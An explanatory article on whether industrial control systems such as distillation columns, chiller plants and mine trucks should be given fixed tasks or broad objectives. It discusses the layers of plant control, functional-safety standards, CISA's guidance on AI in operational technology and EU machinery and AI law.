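# How Much Autonomy to Give an Industrial System: Assigned Tasks or Broad Objectives

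## Tasks, objectives and adaptation in industrial control

Industrial control keeps a physical process, such as a refinery, a paper mill or a fleet of mine trucks, close to the condition its owners want as feed, weather, equipment and orders change. People once did nearly all of this by hand. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) recounts that each valve in the first large chemical plants had its own operator, but this soon became impractical, and automatic controllers took over the valves from the 1920s. The operators moved to control rooms, where they still decide what the plant should be doing, watch measurements and enter the values that the controllers should hold.

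Software can now make many of those decisions too, so a plant's designer has to choose how to delegate them. The designer can specify the tasks, such as holding a set temperature or running steps in a fixed order, or state the desired result and let the system work out how to achieve it. The choice matters most for adaptive systems, which change their own parameters, policies or plans in response to what they observe while running, because they may later behave in ways that nobody has tested.

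### The layers of an automated plant

A distillation column is a good example because control engineers have studied it for decades and several of the recent AI trials use one. It is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling. A reboiler at the bottom turns liquid into vapour, and the flow of this vapour is called the boilup. The vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser at the top, which turns it back into liquid. Some of that liquid leaves as the top product, the distillate, and the rest runs back down the column as reflux. The component that boils more easily collects at the top, and the heavier one leaves at the bottom. More boilup and reflux give purer products but increase steam costs.

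Left alone, a column drifts. Skogestad (2006), in *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control*, compares it to a tank with light material in the upper part and heavy material in the lower: the profile between them slides up or down until the wrong component comes out of one end. A temperature measured partway up shows where the profile lies, so a fast loop from that thermometer to the steam valve can hold it in place. This is regulatory control, the layer of fast, fixed feedback loops that hold each quantity at its setpoint. A typical loop computes its output as

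$$u = b + K_p\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt\right)$$

where *e* is the gap between setpoint and measurement, *b* is the resting position of the valve, *K*ₚ sets how hard the controller reacts to the gap and *T*ᵢ how quickly it responds to a gap that persists. The simulated chemical process in *OperAItor* (2026), a framework that places AI agents above conventional controls, has eight of these loops, each recomputed once a minute. When the cooling water in that simulation warmed by 3 K, the pressure loop opened its valve from about 60 to 69 per cent and the column pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar. Nobody had to decide anything.

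Supervisory control is the slower layer above the regulatory loops. It chooses the setpoints, switches equipment and responds to faults, and a person, a program or an AI model can do this work. In refineries, the usual automatic version is model predictive control, which uses a model of the process to compute the best next moves under stated limits. Optimisation and scheduling sit above supervisory control. Optimisation works out the most profitable targets from prices and a plant model. Skogestad's article in Control Global (2011) gives rough timescales of seconds for the regulatory loops, minutes for supervision, an hour for local optimisation, a day for site-wide optimisation and weeks for scheduling. Each layer sends its decisions to the one below as setpoints. The lower layer should respond at least four times faster than the upper one, and preferably ten times, so that it settles before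 the next setpoint arrives.

Industrial control is less automated than the layered control hierarchy implies. Skogestad notes that decisions above the regulatory loops are often manual and that in industry there is usually no optimisation layer, so economic decisions are left to people or to logic within the control layer. A system given a broad objective therefore takes over decisions that a shift operator and a process engineer used to make together more often than it replaces an older optimiser.

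Researchers have also proposed replacing the whole control stack with a single large controller. In Control Global, Skogestad thought it safe to assume that no normal-sized chemical plant would ever use one, mainly because simple loops work acceptably with far less modelling effort. The practical debate is about what should sit above the loops and choose the setpoints that they hold.

The safety instrumented system stands outside the hierarchy. It shuts down or isolates equipment when a hard limit is crossed, an action engineers call a trip. Control Engineering's *Process Safety* explains that ordinary process control should handle most abnormal situations, and the safety system intervenes when the process goes beyond safe limits. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry body that publishes guidance on functional safety, explains that the process-industry standard IEC 61511 keeps the two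 systems separate because a shared component or design error could disable both at once. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says designers should account for failures even in a control system that has no safety function of its own, because they can make the protective system act more often and so raise the overall chance that protection fails. This applies directly to adaptive supervisors. People set the trip limits at design time, and the layers that run the plant have no authority to change them.

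### One column, three assignments

In assignment (a), an operator gives the column a temperature setpoint, and the loop can only adjust the steam valve. People have already chosen which tray to measure, which valve to pair with it, how aggressively to tune the controller and what temperature to hold. If the feed changes so that this temperature no longer gives the right purity, the loop will still hold it.

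Assignment (b) is a written procedure for changing product grade, say from an ordinary to a purer distillate. For example, the system diverts the distillate to a holding tank and raises the reflux setpoint in small steps over an hour. It waits until the tray temperature has stayed within half a degree for thirty minutes, then takes a sample. If the sample meets the new specification, the system sends the product to its tank; if not, it stops and calls the operator. The system now issues setpoints and judges when to move on, which the operator did in assignment (a). But people wrote the order of the steps, the speed of the ramp and the test for finishing. Both assignments are task-level control, in which people specify the steps or setpoints and the system carries out or holds them.

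With assignment (c) the operator asks for the least energy per tonne of distillate, within purity and demand limits. Jacobsen and Skogestad (2012), in *Active Constraint Regions for Optimal Operation of Distillation Columns*, write the column's objective in money, as the cost of feed and boilup minus the value of the two products. Adapted to energy, it becomes

$$\min_{F,\,L,\,V}\; E = \frac{h\,V}{m\,D}$$

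subject to

$$x_D \ge 0.95,\quad x_B \ge 0.99,\quad D_{\min}\le D\le D_{\max},\quad V\le V_{\max}$$

and to the equations that describe how the column behaves. *F* is the feed, *L* the reflux, *V* the boilup and *D* the distillate, all in moles per second; *h* is the heat needed to vaporise a mole and *m* the mass of a mole of product. The two *x* terms are the purities of the top and bottom products, with the limits that Jacobsen and Skogestad used. *V*ₘₐₓ is the most vapour the column can handle. Since *h* and *m* hardly vary, the system is in effect looking for the smallest ratio of boilup to distillate.

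The system has to find a temperature, which these lines don't specify, along with a reflux and a feed rate. It has to find them again whenever the feed composition changes.

Worked figures from Jacobsen and Skogestad show that maximising profit and minimising energy per tonne, which a manager might treat as interchangeable objectives, can lead to different setpoints for a distillation column. In their example, the distillate sells for twice the price of the bottom product. When energy costs 0.01 dollars per mole of boilup, the most profitable operation purifies the bottoms to 99.2 per cent, above the required 99.0 per cent, because light material recovered from the bottoms sells at the higher price. By their flow figures, this takes 5.51 moles of boilup per mole of distillate. At 0.015 dollars, the extra purity no longer pays, so the most profitable operation returns to the 99.0 per cent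 limit and the ratio drops to 5.35. An objective of least energy per tonne would keep the bottoms at 99.0 per cent whatever the price of steam, and would therefore earn slightly less when energy is cheap.

The objective doesn't determine the production rate within the demand limits. In this model, all the flows rise in proportion to the feed as long as both purities stay at their limits, so energy per tonne is the same at any rate. A system pursuing the objective will therefore settle on a rate for reasons unrelated to what the operator asked for. Above a feed of 1.435 moles per second, the boilup hits its ceiling, which caps the distillate at about 0.75 moles per second. The system can meet higher demand only by relaxing one of the limits. Unless people have said beforehand which one, it must stop and ask.

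| Decision | (a) Temperature setpoint | (b) Grade-change procedure | (c) Least energy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the steam valve | System | System | System |
| When to begin the next step | People | System, by a written test | System |
| Temperature and reflux setpoints | People | People, in the procedure | System |
| How far to exceed a purity limit | People | People | System |
| Production rate within the demand limits | People | People | System |
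| Purity, demand and equipment limits | People | People | People |
| What to minimise | People | People | People |
| Trip limits | People | People | People |

### Automation, intelligence and autonomy

Engineers would call all three arrangements automated. Whether any of them is autonomous depends on the definition, and the literature offers many. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 200 publications and defines an industrial autonomous system as "a delimited technical system" that, systematically and without external intervention, "achieves its set objectives despite uncertain environmental conditions".

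Müller and colleagues derive four characteristics from the definition. Systematic process execution means being able to run modelled processes, which the column's loops and procedures already do. Adaptability means changing behaviour automatically to reach the goal when surroundings change, as when the column's supervisor picks new setpoints for a heavier feed. Self-governance means managing the system's own resources, here steam, cooling water and tank space, without outside interference. Self-containedness requires that someone has stated the goals and scope precisely, including for how long or in which states the system can operate without people. For a plant, this comes close to a written operating envelope, the range of states and actions within which the system is allowed to run. Because of this last requirement, Müller and colleagues classify most vehicles as only intelligent and automated,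 while they classify a network of self-calibrating roadside sensors as autonomous. They argue that nobody has defined the vehicles' scope well enough.

Under this definition, designers fix the final objectives before autonomous operation starts, and the system may choose and revise only the intermediate goals ("instrumental" goals in the survey) that lead to them. In assignment (c), the final objective is low energy use per tonne within the limits, and the intermediate goals include a bottoms purity of 99.0 per cent and the tray temperature that produces it. In assignment (a), the same temperature was the final objective, so the loop was not allowed to change it. The rule is a good way to state what a designer intends, but as part of a definition it provides no mechanism to keep a badly built system from drifting off its objective, and it does not guarantee that the objective was the right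 one.

Following a German standard, Müller and colleagues define automation as executing predetermined decision rules step by step, or running a process continuously according to defined relationships. These match assignments (b) and (a), respectively, almost exactly. They take their definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter, who describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An autonomous system must also work without human intervention. A program that solves the energy problem well and prints its answer for an operator to approve is intelligent but not autonomous.

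Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calls a system autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and under a set of uncertainties, if it can reach those goals by itself, whether by clever means or simple ones. By this definition even the temperature loop has a little autonomy, with respect to one temperature and the ordinary disturbances of the feed, whereas in the Stuttgart survey's terms it would be plain automation. His comparison of an airport train with a city car shows why this definition is appealing. Both carry passengers from one place to another, but the train runs on rails that nobody is likely to cross, while the car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers. A designer who adopts his definition has to name the disturbances along with the goal, which isn't necessary when simply claiming that a plant is autonomous or giving it a numbered level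 of autonomy.

Neither definition determines what a system is allowed to do. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats that question separately, using autonomy to specify which decisions people delegate and when a human has to take part. Capability is what a system is technically able to do, and authority is what it is permitted to do without asking. The program that prints advice has the same capability when it is wired to the setpoints, but far more authority. Most disputes over industrial autonomy are about authority, though people often argue them as if they were about capability.

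### What changes when a system adapts

How adaptive a system is does not determine how much authority it has. A temperature loop may retune itself while holding the setpoint an operator gave it, whereas an optimiser may work on assignment (c) for years with a model that nobody has updated. It also matters whether the system changes its parameters, a policy it has learned, or a plan.

The oldest form of adaptation in industrial control is changing a controller's parameters. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, ran a simulated column whose conventional controllers had fixed gains tuned at one operating point, and those gains did not carry over to feed rates 20 per cent higher or lower. The standard remedy is gain scheduling, in which an engineer writes a function that sets *K*ₚ and *T*ᵢ from a measured quantity such as the feed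 rate. The engineer can therefore list every setting the controller could reach. Engineers lose that assurance with controllers that estimate their parameters from the running plant, which also have their own failure modes.

A learned policy maps measurements to control moves, and is produced by training rather than written by an engineer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer for beginners, applies the method to a simulated distillation column. The learning program tries values of boilup and reflux, receives a reward based on the result, and gradually shifts towards moves that score well. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) uses a model of a 25-stage column with 99 per cent purity at each end. Once engineers fix the weights of such a network, it responds to the plant but no longer learns from it.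 It adapts again only through further training, which is the slowest of the three feedback loops that *Physical AI* distinguishes. The other two are correcting motion or force in real time and revising plans during a task.

A language model adapts an industrial system by changing its plan. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, builds automation around tasks that the system interprets and solves at run time, instead of processes fixed in advance. Rosenthal's column is a small example. Every five minutes, a program writes the product compositions, flows, accumulated error and feed conditions into a prompt. The model returns two composition targets and a written rationale. A rule-based check rejects targets that are physically impossible or in the wrong order, and passes accepted targets to the regulatory layer. The model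 does not control the valves directly. Its weights stay the same between cycles, so any adaptation comes from how it interprets the latest prompt. This is a language-model supervisor, meaning a large language model that makes supervisory decisions above unchanged regulatory loops.

For a designer, the practical difference between these approaches is what people can examine and when. An engineer can read a gain schedule before the plant starts. A trained policy cannot be read this way because, as Rosenthal puts it, the evidence is concentrated in the weights, so engineers have to test it instead. A plan made at run time cannot be examined in advance, but each plan is a separate proposal in plain language that a person or a program can check before it reaches the column. The value of that check is an empirical question.

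The way a system adapts does not determine which layer of the control hierarchy it occupies. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), a review, describes learned components that support any layer or replace an optimiser or a model predictive controller. A designer therefore has to decide both how a system may adapt and how much it may decide. Engineers and researchers have given three main answers to the second question. Advocates of task-level control want people to specify the steps and setpoints, so that someone knows in advance what the plant will do. Advocates of broad objectives want people to state the result and the limits and leave the rest to the system, because nobody can specify beforehand the right response to every combination of feed, price and fault. Others would grant authority function by function, so that the same system might set the reflux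 freely, propose a grade change for an operator to approve, and have no say over the trip limits.

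## The case for task-level control

Advocates of keeping objectives with people can accept that the system is competent and would usually find a better reflux rate than the shift operator does. But they doubt that anyone could establish, before the plant runs, that all the system's choices will be safe, and they would rather give up some efficiency than find out by running the plant.

### Studying, testing and answering for a procedure

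Before a plant starts up, engineers check the design for ways it could hurt someone. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes each part of the plant and each step of a procedure and asks what would happen with too much flow, too little, none, or flow at the wrong time. The grade change in assignment (b) suits this method well. The team will ask what happens if the valve to the holding tank sticks, or if the reflux ramp runs twice as fast as written. Ten steps with six such questions each make sixty cases, which a team can work through.

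If a system makes its plan as it goes along, the steps can't be listed in advance. The language-model supervisor in Rosenthal's simulation sets two composition targets every five minutes. Even if it could only raise, lower or leave each target, it would have nine options at every decision and 9¹², or about 280 billion, possible sequences in an hour.

Engineers can study the operating envelope instead of every route the system might take through it. The route matters much less if every combination of states inside the envelope is safe, but separate limits on each variable don't guarantee that, because the variables depend on one another. A high boilup, for example, may be harmless when the condenser has plenty of cooling water and dangerous when it doesn't, so limiting the two separately can allow an unsafe combination. Specifying the safe combinations takes much the same study as writing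 a procedure, and it covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. A procedure has that weakness too, but it at least keeps the plant on a path that people have examined.

Testing also needs a specification, because a tester has to know what counts as a failure. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's word-for-word adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the problems that arise without one. In machine learning, training data take the place of the specification, so engineers can't trace a behaviour back to a particular requirement. Ordinary safety software has a separate safeguard for each hazard, which engineers can test one at a time, but in a trained network, data that developers add to deal with one hazard may change how the network handles another. If the system keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away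 from what engineers tested, and the version that an assessor certified is no longer the one in use.

These objections apply to learned models in general, even a neural network that only holds a temperature. Most of them do not apply to an optimiser built on explicit equations, however broad its objective. They are harder to answer when a learned model has a broad objective, because each extra decision the system may take multiplies the situations a test has to cover.

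Errors in a plant are also harder to undo than errors in software. A programmer can restore a database from last night's backup. Operators can send off-specification distillate back through the column, using more steam, but they can't recover vented gas or mend a burst vessel, so trial and error is a poor way to learn on live equipment. TR 5469 warns about controllers that explore by randomly changing process parameters while connected to a dangerous process, and rates the risk at least as high as that of a robot or an unmanned aircraft exploring its surroundings.

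Task-level control also makes it easier to establish who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a grade change under assignment (b) ends with too much pressure in the column. Investigators compare the log with the procedure. If the system followed the steps, the steps were wrong, and the plant has a record of who wrote and approved them. If it didn't, the equipment or the software failed, and the maintenance team or the supplier has to explain why. Under assignment (c), the log shows a series of setpoints that no person chose. The manager who wrote the objective, the vendor that trained the model and the operator who left it running can each blame one of the others. The model's explanation may not help, since, as TR 5469 acknowledges, an AI system can explain a decision clearly and coherently but inaccurately. The plant's owner answers to the regulator under either assignment, but under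 (c) may be unable to find the mistake and correct it.

### What functional-safety standards require

Engineers have long designed protective systems this way. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on these systems working when they are needed. Manufacturers of such equipment follow the international standard IEC 61508, and process plants follow IEC 61511. In a talk to engineers, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2024) explained that a safety instrumented system in a process plant performs one or more safety functions, each consisting of a sensor, a logic solver and a final element such as a valve. On the column, one function might shut off the steam when the pressure crosses a limit, which is task-level control in its simplest form, with one condition and one action.

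A hazard and risk analysis determines how reliable each function has to be, and the analysts express the answer as a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means that it fails somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times the process calls on it, and each higher level divides those figures by ten. The expected frequency of accidents is then roughly

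$$f = D \times P$$

where *D* is the number of times a year that the process calls on the function and *P* is the probability that the function fails when it does. Suppose the column's pressure reaches its limit once in ten years and the function fails once in a hundred calls. The plant can expect an accident once in a thousand years. A new supervisor that drives the pressure to its limit every two years raises this to once in two hundred, although nobody has touched the safety system. HSE's warning about control systems with no safety function of their own comes down to this multiplication.

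IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a relay burning out, from systematic faults, which people introduce during design and development. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are systematic, and the standard deals with them by controlling how people specify, write, review and test it. Many of these methods are hard to apply when a model learns its behaviour from data. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the software part of the standard's 2010 edition does not recommend AI at any level above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This guidance is advisory, although some other functional-safety standards forbid AI outright, according to TR 5469.

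ISO and IEC published TR 5469 to help developers who want to use AI anyway. It sorts AI into usage levels, from A1 to D, by how the AI relates to the safety function. The examples in the column below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the column | May it learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to take automated decisions | A network that decides when to shut off the steam | No |
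| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to take automated decisions | A diagnostic that flags a faulty pressure sensor | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A tool that drafts the trip logic | No |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool that helps design a sensor diagnostic | No |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A supervisor whose setpoints change how often the column trips | No |
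| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to segregation | An energy forecast on an isolated computer | Yes |

A second scale classifies the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards. Class II needs extra methods as well, and for class III no methods are yet known that would reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong in class II or III than in class I. For class III, the report offers no acceptable route at any level from A1 to C.

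Level C matters most for the choice between tasks and objectives. An energy-saving supervisor has no safety function, but its setpoints can change how often the column trips, and TR 5469 gives a change in this demand rate as its example of level C. At that level, any learning must finish before the system goes into service. A supervisor that keeps retraining itself on the running column would have to qualify for level D, which means its designers must segregate it and constrain its behaviour until it has no effect on the safety function. A language model with fixed weights meets the condition on learning even though it writes a new plan every five minutes, because the table contains no matching restriction on planning.

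*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational-safety body KAN's 2022 commentary on the draft, pointed out that the levels also don't reflect the actual risk from the whole installation. They rank an AI system by its possible influence on a safety function, so an AI that trips one small pump ranks above a supervisor that steers an entire refinery.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the series covers the same uses, including AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The first part is titled "Requirements", which suggests something firmer than a report on possible methods. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, a set of example applications, closed on 11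 April 2026.

### The 2025 guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries extended this caution from protective systems to plant control in general. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers the computers and instruments that run physical equipment in critical infrastructure. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

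For control decisions other than safety decisions, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delay before a model responds. Every process that depends on AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must become before the plant switches back. Before buying anything, they should also ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies say predictive models are typically used in the layers near the equipment, and language models in the business systems above, where they might work on data exported from the plant.

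The guidance includes an invented case that shows the kind of delegation the agencies are comfortable with. An AI system reads data from an industrial generator and predicts failures thirty days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by a quarter. The agencies describe a monitoring arrangement in which such a system can read plant data but not write to the controls, and people decide whether to act on its recommendations. ExxonMobil has similarly limited one of its own systems to an advisory role.

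The agencies do not rule out more autonomy than this. They foresee AI that directly updates control logic, and ask owners to build in points where a safety threshold, an alternative sensor or a change of state brings a person into the decision. They warn that with such systems a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They state plainly that humans are responsible for functional safety, and advise plants to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

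This advice is for the owners of waterworks, dams and power systems, where a failure can hurt people far from the site. A paper mill that risks only its own output could reasonably delegate more. The advice also predates the 2026 trials of language models on simulated plants. It is based on known ways that AI fails, such as drift and fabrication, without an estimate of how often they occur.

### European law on machines that learn

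European Union law comes closer to requiring task-level control. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, which includes robots, presses and mine trucks but probably not a distillation column by itself. Several provisions deal with "self-evolving" behaviour, which in practice means behaviour that a machine changes by learning.

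The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond "its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must arrange for the data to be kept for a year. If the safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it.

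These rules permit adaptation within assessed limits. They prohibit learned changes only if these could lead to a hazardous situation, so a palletising robot may learn a faster path through the space its manufacturer has assessed. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intended. Changes the manufacturer foresaw and planned don't count as "substantial modifications", the regulation's term for alterations serious enough to need new guards or other protective measures.

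The European Union does not prescribe how narrow a "task" has to be. A manufacturer could define it as making one weld or as clearing a warehouse floor by the evening, provided that the risk assessment covers whatever the machine might do along the way. The second definition is close to a broad objective and much harder to assess, so the law favours narrow tasks mainly by making them easier to justify.

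The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets duties according to an AI system's purpose and the consequences of its failure. Its strictest requirements for industry apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

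The legal status of a supervisor with an objective such as least energy per tonne depends on the "unless" clause. The supervisor's purpose is plainly performance, but whether its failure would endanger anyone depends on the plant around it. A designer with an independent trip system can argue that the worst result is a shutdown. By that argument, the separation of control from protection that IEC 61511 requires would affect the supervisor's legal status as well as the plant's safety. Regulators and courts will have to decide how far to accept this argument.

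The 2026 amendments also exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives collision-avoidance devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of affected AI. It cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, places critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses, which have an earlier deadline than AI built into products.

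| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act, with the new definition of a safety component |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for stand-alone AI systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, and the latest date for the equivalent rules on machinery |

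From January 2027, a learning machine in Europe will have to stay within its defined task and movement space, but the more detailed requirements modelled on the AI Act may not be in place until about eighteen months later.

### Driverless trucks in a closed mine

Driverless haulage in open-pit mines applies task-level control to very large machines. A dispatch system assigns each truck a destination and a route, and the trucks run in areas that the mine has closed to ordinary traffic. Each truck steers, brakes and keeps its distance, often while carrying more than two hundred tonnes, but it does not decide where the ore goes or how much the mine digs.

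The European Union's rules on autonomous mobile machinery would make much of this layout compulsory for any truck that a manufacturer sells there after January 2027. Depending on the risk assessment, the truck must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both. A supervisor watches from a distance and receives alerts about dangerous or unforeseen situations. The supervisor may stop the truck, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its movements and working area, directly or through a camera. The truck must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is off.

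The truck must also perform its own safety functions while it carries out the supervisor's orders, so a mistaken order to move doesn't switch off obstacle detection. The regulation limits the supervisor's authority as well as the machine's, which few descriptions of human oversight do.

Much of the appeal comes from the closed zone. The haul truck is closer to Antsaklis's airport train than to his city car, because the mine's owner has removed most of the other traffic. People still have to enter to grade the roads or repair a truck, and each entry weakens the assumption that the zone is closed. The arrangement should transfer well to quarries and container yards, where one owner controls access. It transfers less well to a chemical plant, because restricting access doesn't prevent a change in feed composition or a warm spell that heats the cooling water.

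### When nobody wrote the right procedure

A specified task covers only the situations its writers foresaw. If the column's feed turns heavier on the night a valve sticks and the cooling water warms, the grade-change procedure stops and calls the operator. Critics of task-level control object that this leaves people with the hardest cases and the least time. The operators may also be out of practice; CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI. A handover can also make things worse, as in TR 5469's example of a driver who takes the wheel without noticing black ice or understanding why the automatic system is driving so carefully.

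The alternative to calling someone is to shut down. Shutting down interrupts production and has its own hazards, because operators have to take the equipment through temperatures and pressures it rarely reaches in normal operation. For a waterworks or a power station, stopping may be the harm the owner wants to prevent.

Advocates of task-level control reply that a stop is at least a known quantity, which engineers have studied and operators have rehearsed. Let *S* be the cost of stopping, including its hazards, *L* the loss if an improvised response goes wrong, and *q* the probability that it does. Leaving smaller costs aside, improvising is worthwhile only if

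$$qL < S$$

Suppose a stop costs 200,000 dollars and an accident costs 500 million. Then *q* has to be below 1 in 2,500. A very good system might achieve that, but its owner would struggle to prove it. The owner would need about 3/*q* trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *q*. Here that means 7,500 unforeseen situations without an accident. No plant meets that many, and a simulator can supply only the situations that its builders could imagine.

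Procedures also improve. After each stop, engineers work out what happened and add a step or an alarm, which goes through the same hazard study as the rest of the procedure. The plant therefore adapts through people, over days or weeks. The regulatory loops absorb many disturbances before the procedure is needed, and conventional control has performed well against AI supervisors in simulation.

The inequality also shows where the reply fails. If the worst result of a poor reflux setpoint is a tank of off-specification distillate worth 20,000 dollars, *L* is smaller than *S*, and the system should try something rather than stop, whatever its error rate. Most of the choices in assignment (c) are like this, as long as the trip system prevents the expensive outcomes and the supervisor doesn't trigger it much more often than before. For those choices, having people specify every setpoint in advance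 adds little safety and costs the plant whatever a better setpoint would have saved.

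## The case for assigning broad objectives

A distillation column running at a safe but wasteful reflux rate wastes a little steam every hour without triggering an alarm. Advocates of broad objectives start from this kind of waste and argue that a system that reads data from the whole plant every few minutes can find settings to reduce it more easily than a procedure writer can. Control equipment manufacturers, automation researchers and engineers who build learning controllers all hold versions of this view, though they disagree about how much of the existing control system should remain.

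### Situations that nobody listed

*A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (Sigel and Jazdi, 2025) describes a driverless warehouse vehicle that finds a pallet in its path. The vehicle cannot steer around the pallet or lift it, so it stops and waits for a worker. Another vehicle in the fleet can carry pallets and could clear the path, but nobody programmed it to do so. Under the paper's proposal, the fleet would work out this solution at run time. It would use sensor data to describe the scene, identify what is blocking the goal, simulate several remedies on a software model of the fleet and carry out the best one.

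A rule written for pallets would not cover a ladder left in the aisle. Control Design's *The 6 levels of industrial autonomy* (2021) describes how engineers in the 1970s tried expert systems, which used rules to imitate operators. The systems usually needed too many rules, and they could not outperform the operators they copied. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave a similar reason for applying machine learning to data centre cooling: people cannot write rules for every operating scenario, and a model tuned for one site may not suit another because each has its own layout and surroundings.

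Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Industrial Agentic AI* that a language-model agent that breaks a goal into tasks, and revises its plan as results come in, should cope better than an agent that reacts to events one at a time. They expect the advantage to be greatest where disturbances are frequent and tasks depend on each other, as in production scheduling.

A situation the designers didn't foresee may also be new to the system, which weakens the case for broad objectives. A trained policy has learned only from what its data or simulator contained, and a language model may misjudge a scene that no text describes. Sigel and Jazdi concede much of this. They prefer rules for normal operation, keep autonomous problem-solving for exceptions, and want a check on any safety-critical action. Their proposal was also still a concept, and they had not yet built the prototype. It is most convincing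 for cases like the pallet, where a failed attempt wastes a few minutes.

### What a fixed setting wastes

The economic argument is easiest to see in the cooling plant of a large building. Machines called chillers cool the water that serves the air conditioning, and they pass the heat to a second loop, the condenser water. A cooling tower outdoors then cools that loop by evaporation. If the tower works harder, the condenser water gets colder and the chillers need less power. With *T* as the temperature of the condenser water, the plant's power is roughly

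$$P(T) = P_{\text{tower}}(T) + P_{\text{chiller}}(T)$$

and it is lowest where

$$\frac{dP_{\text{chiller}}}{dT} = -\frac{dP_{\text{tower}}}{dT}$$

that is, where one more degree of cooling at the tower costs exactly as much power as it saves in the chillers. Both curves move with the weather, the humidity, the demand for cooling and the number of machines running. A fixed *T* can therefore be right only some of the time.

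Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found a conventional controller holding this temperature setpoint constant. They also found that the best number of chillers changed with demand. In mild weather, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling, and less when it needed 800. (A ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts.)

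Equipment changes too. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them. The settings an engineer tuned when the plant was new gradually stop fitting it, and few owners pay to retune a working plant every year.

Model predictive control can pursue the same objective without machine learning. Luo and colleagues chose learning because a predictive controller would need a detailed physical model of each building, which someone has to develop, validate and maintain. The wasted energy is a reason to give the system an objective whether or not it learns.

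### More connections than an operator can follow

In Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, an article for the equipment maker ABB, the main advantage of machine learning over an ordinary loop is that it can relate hundreds or thousands of quantities at once. The chiller plant shows how quickly the possibilities multiply. The controller that Luo and colleagues built has twelve settings, of which seven are continuous, such as temperatures and flows, and five are counts of machines. Trying only four values of each continuous setting gives

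$$4^7\times(4\times3\times3\times3\times4)\approx 7.1\text{ million}$$

combinations, and the best one may be different an hour later. No operator can compare them. Once the program has removed the combinations that break a limit, it scores up to 100,000 of the rest within a minute.

Wiese responds to the objection that a control loop is deterministic while machine learning is probabilistic. He agrees that a single loop is deterministic but doubts that a system of several thousand is. Strictly speaking, a system made of deterministic loops is still deterministic, but his doubt is reasonable in practice because nobody can predict by hand how thousands of loops will interact.

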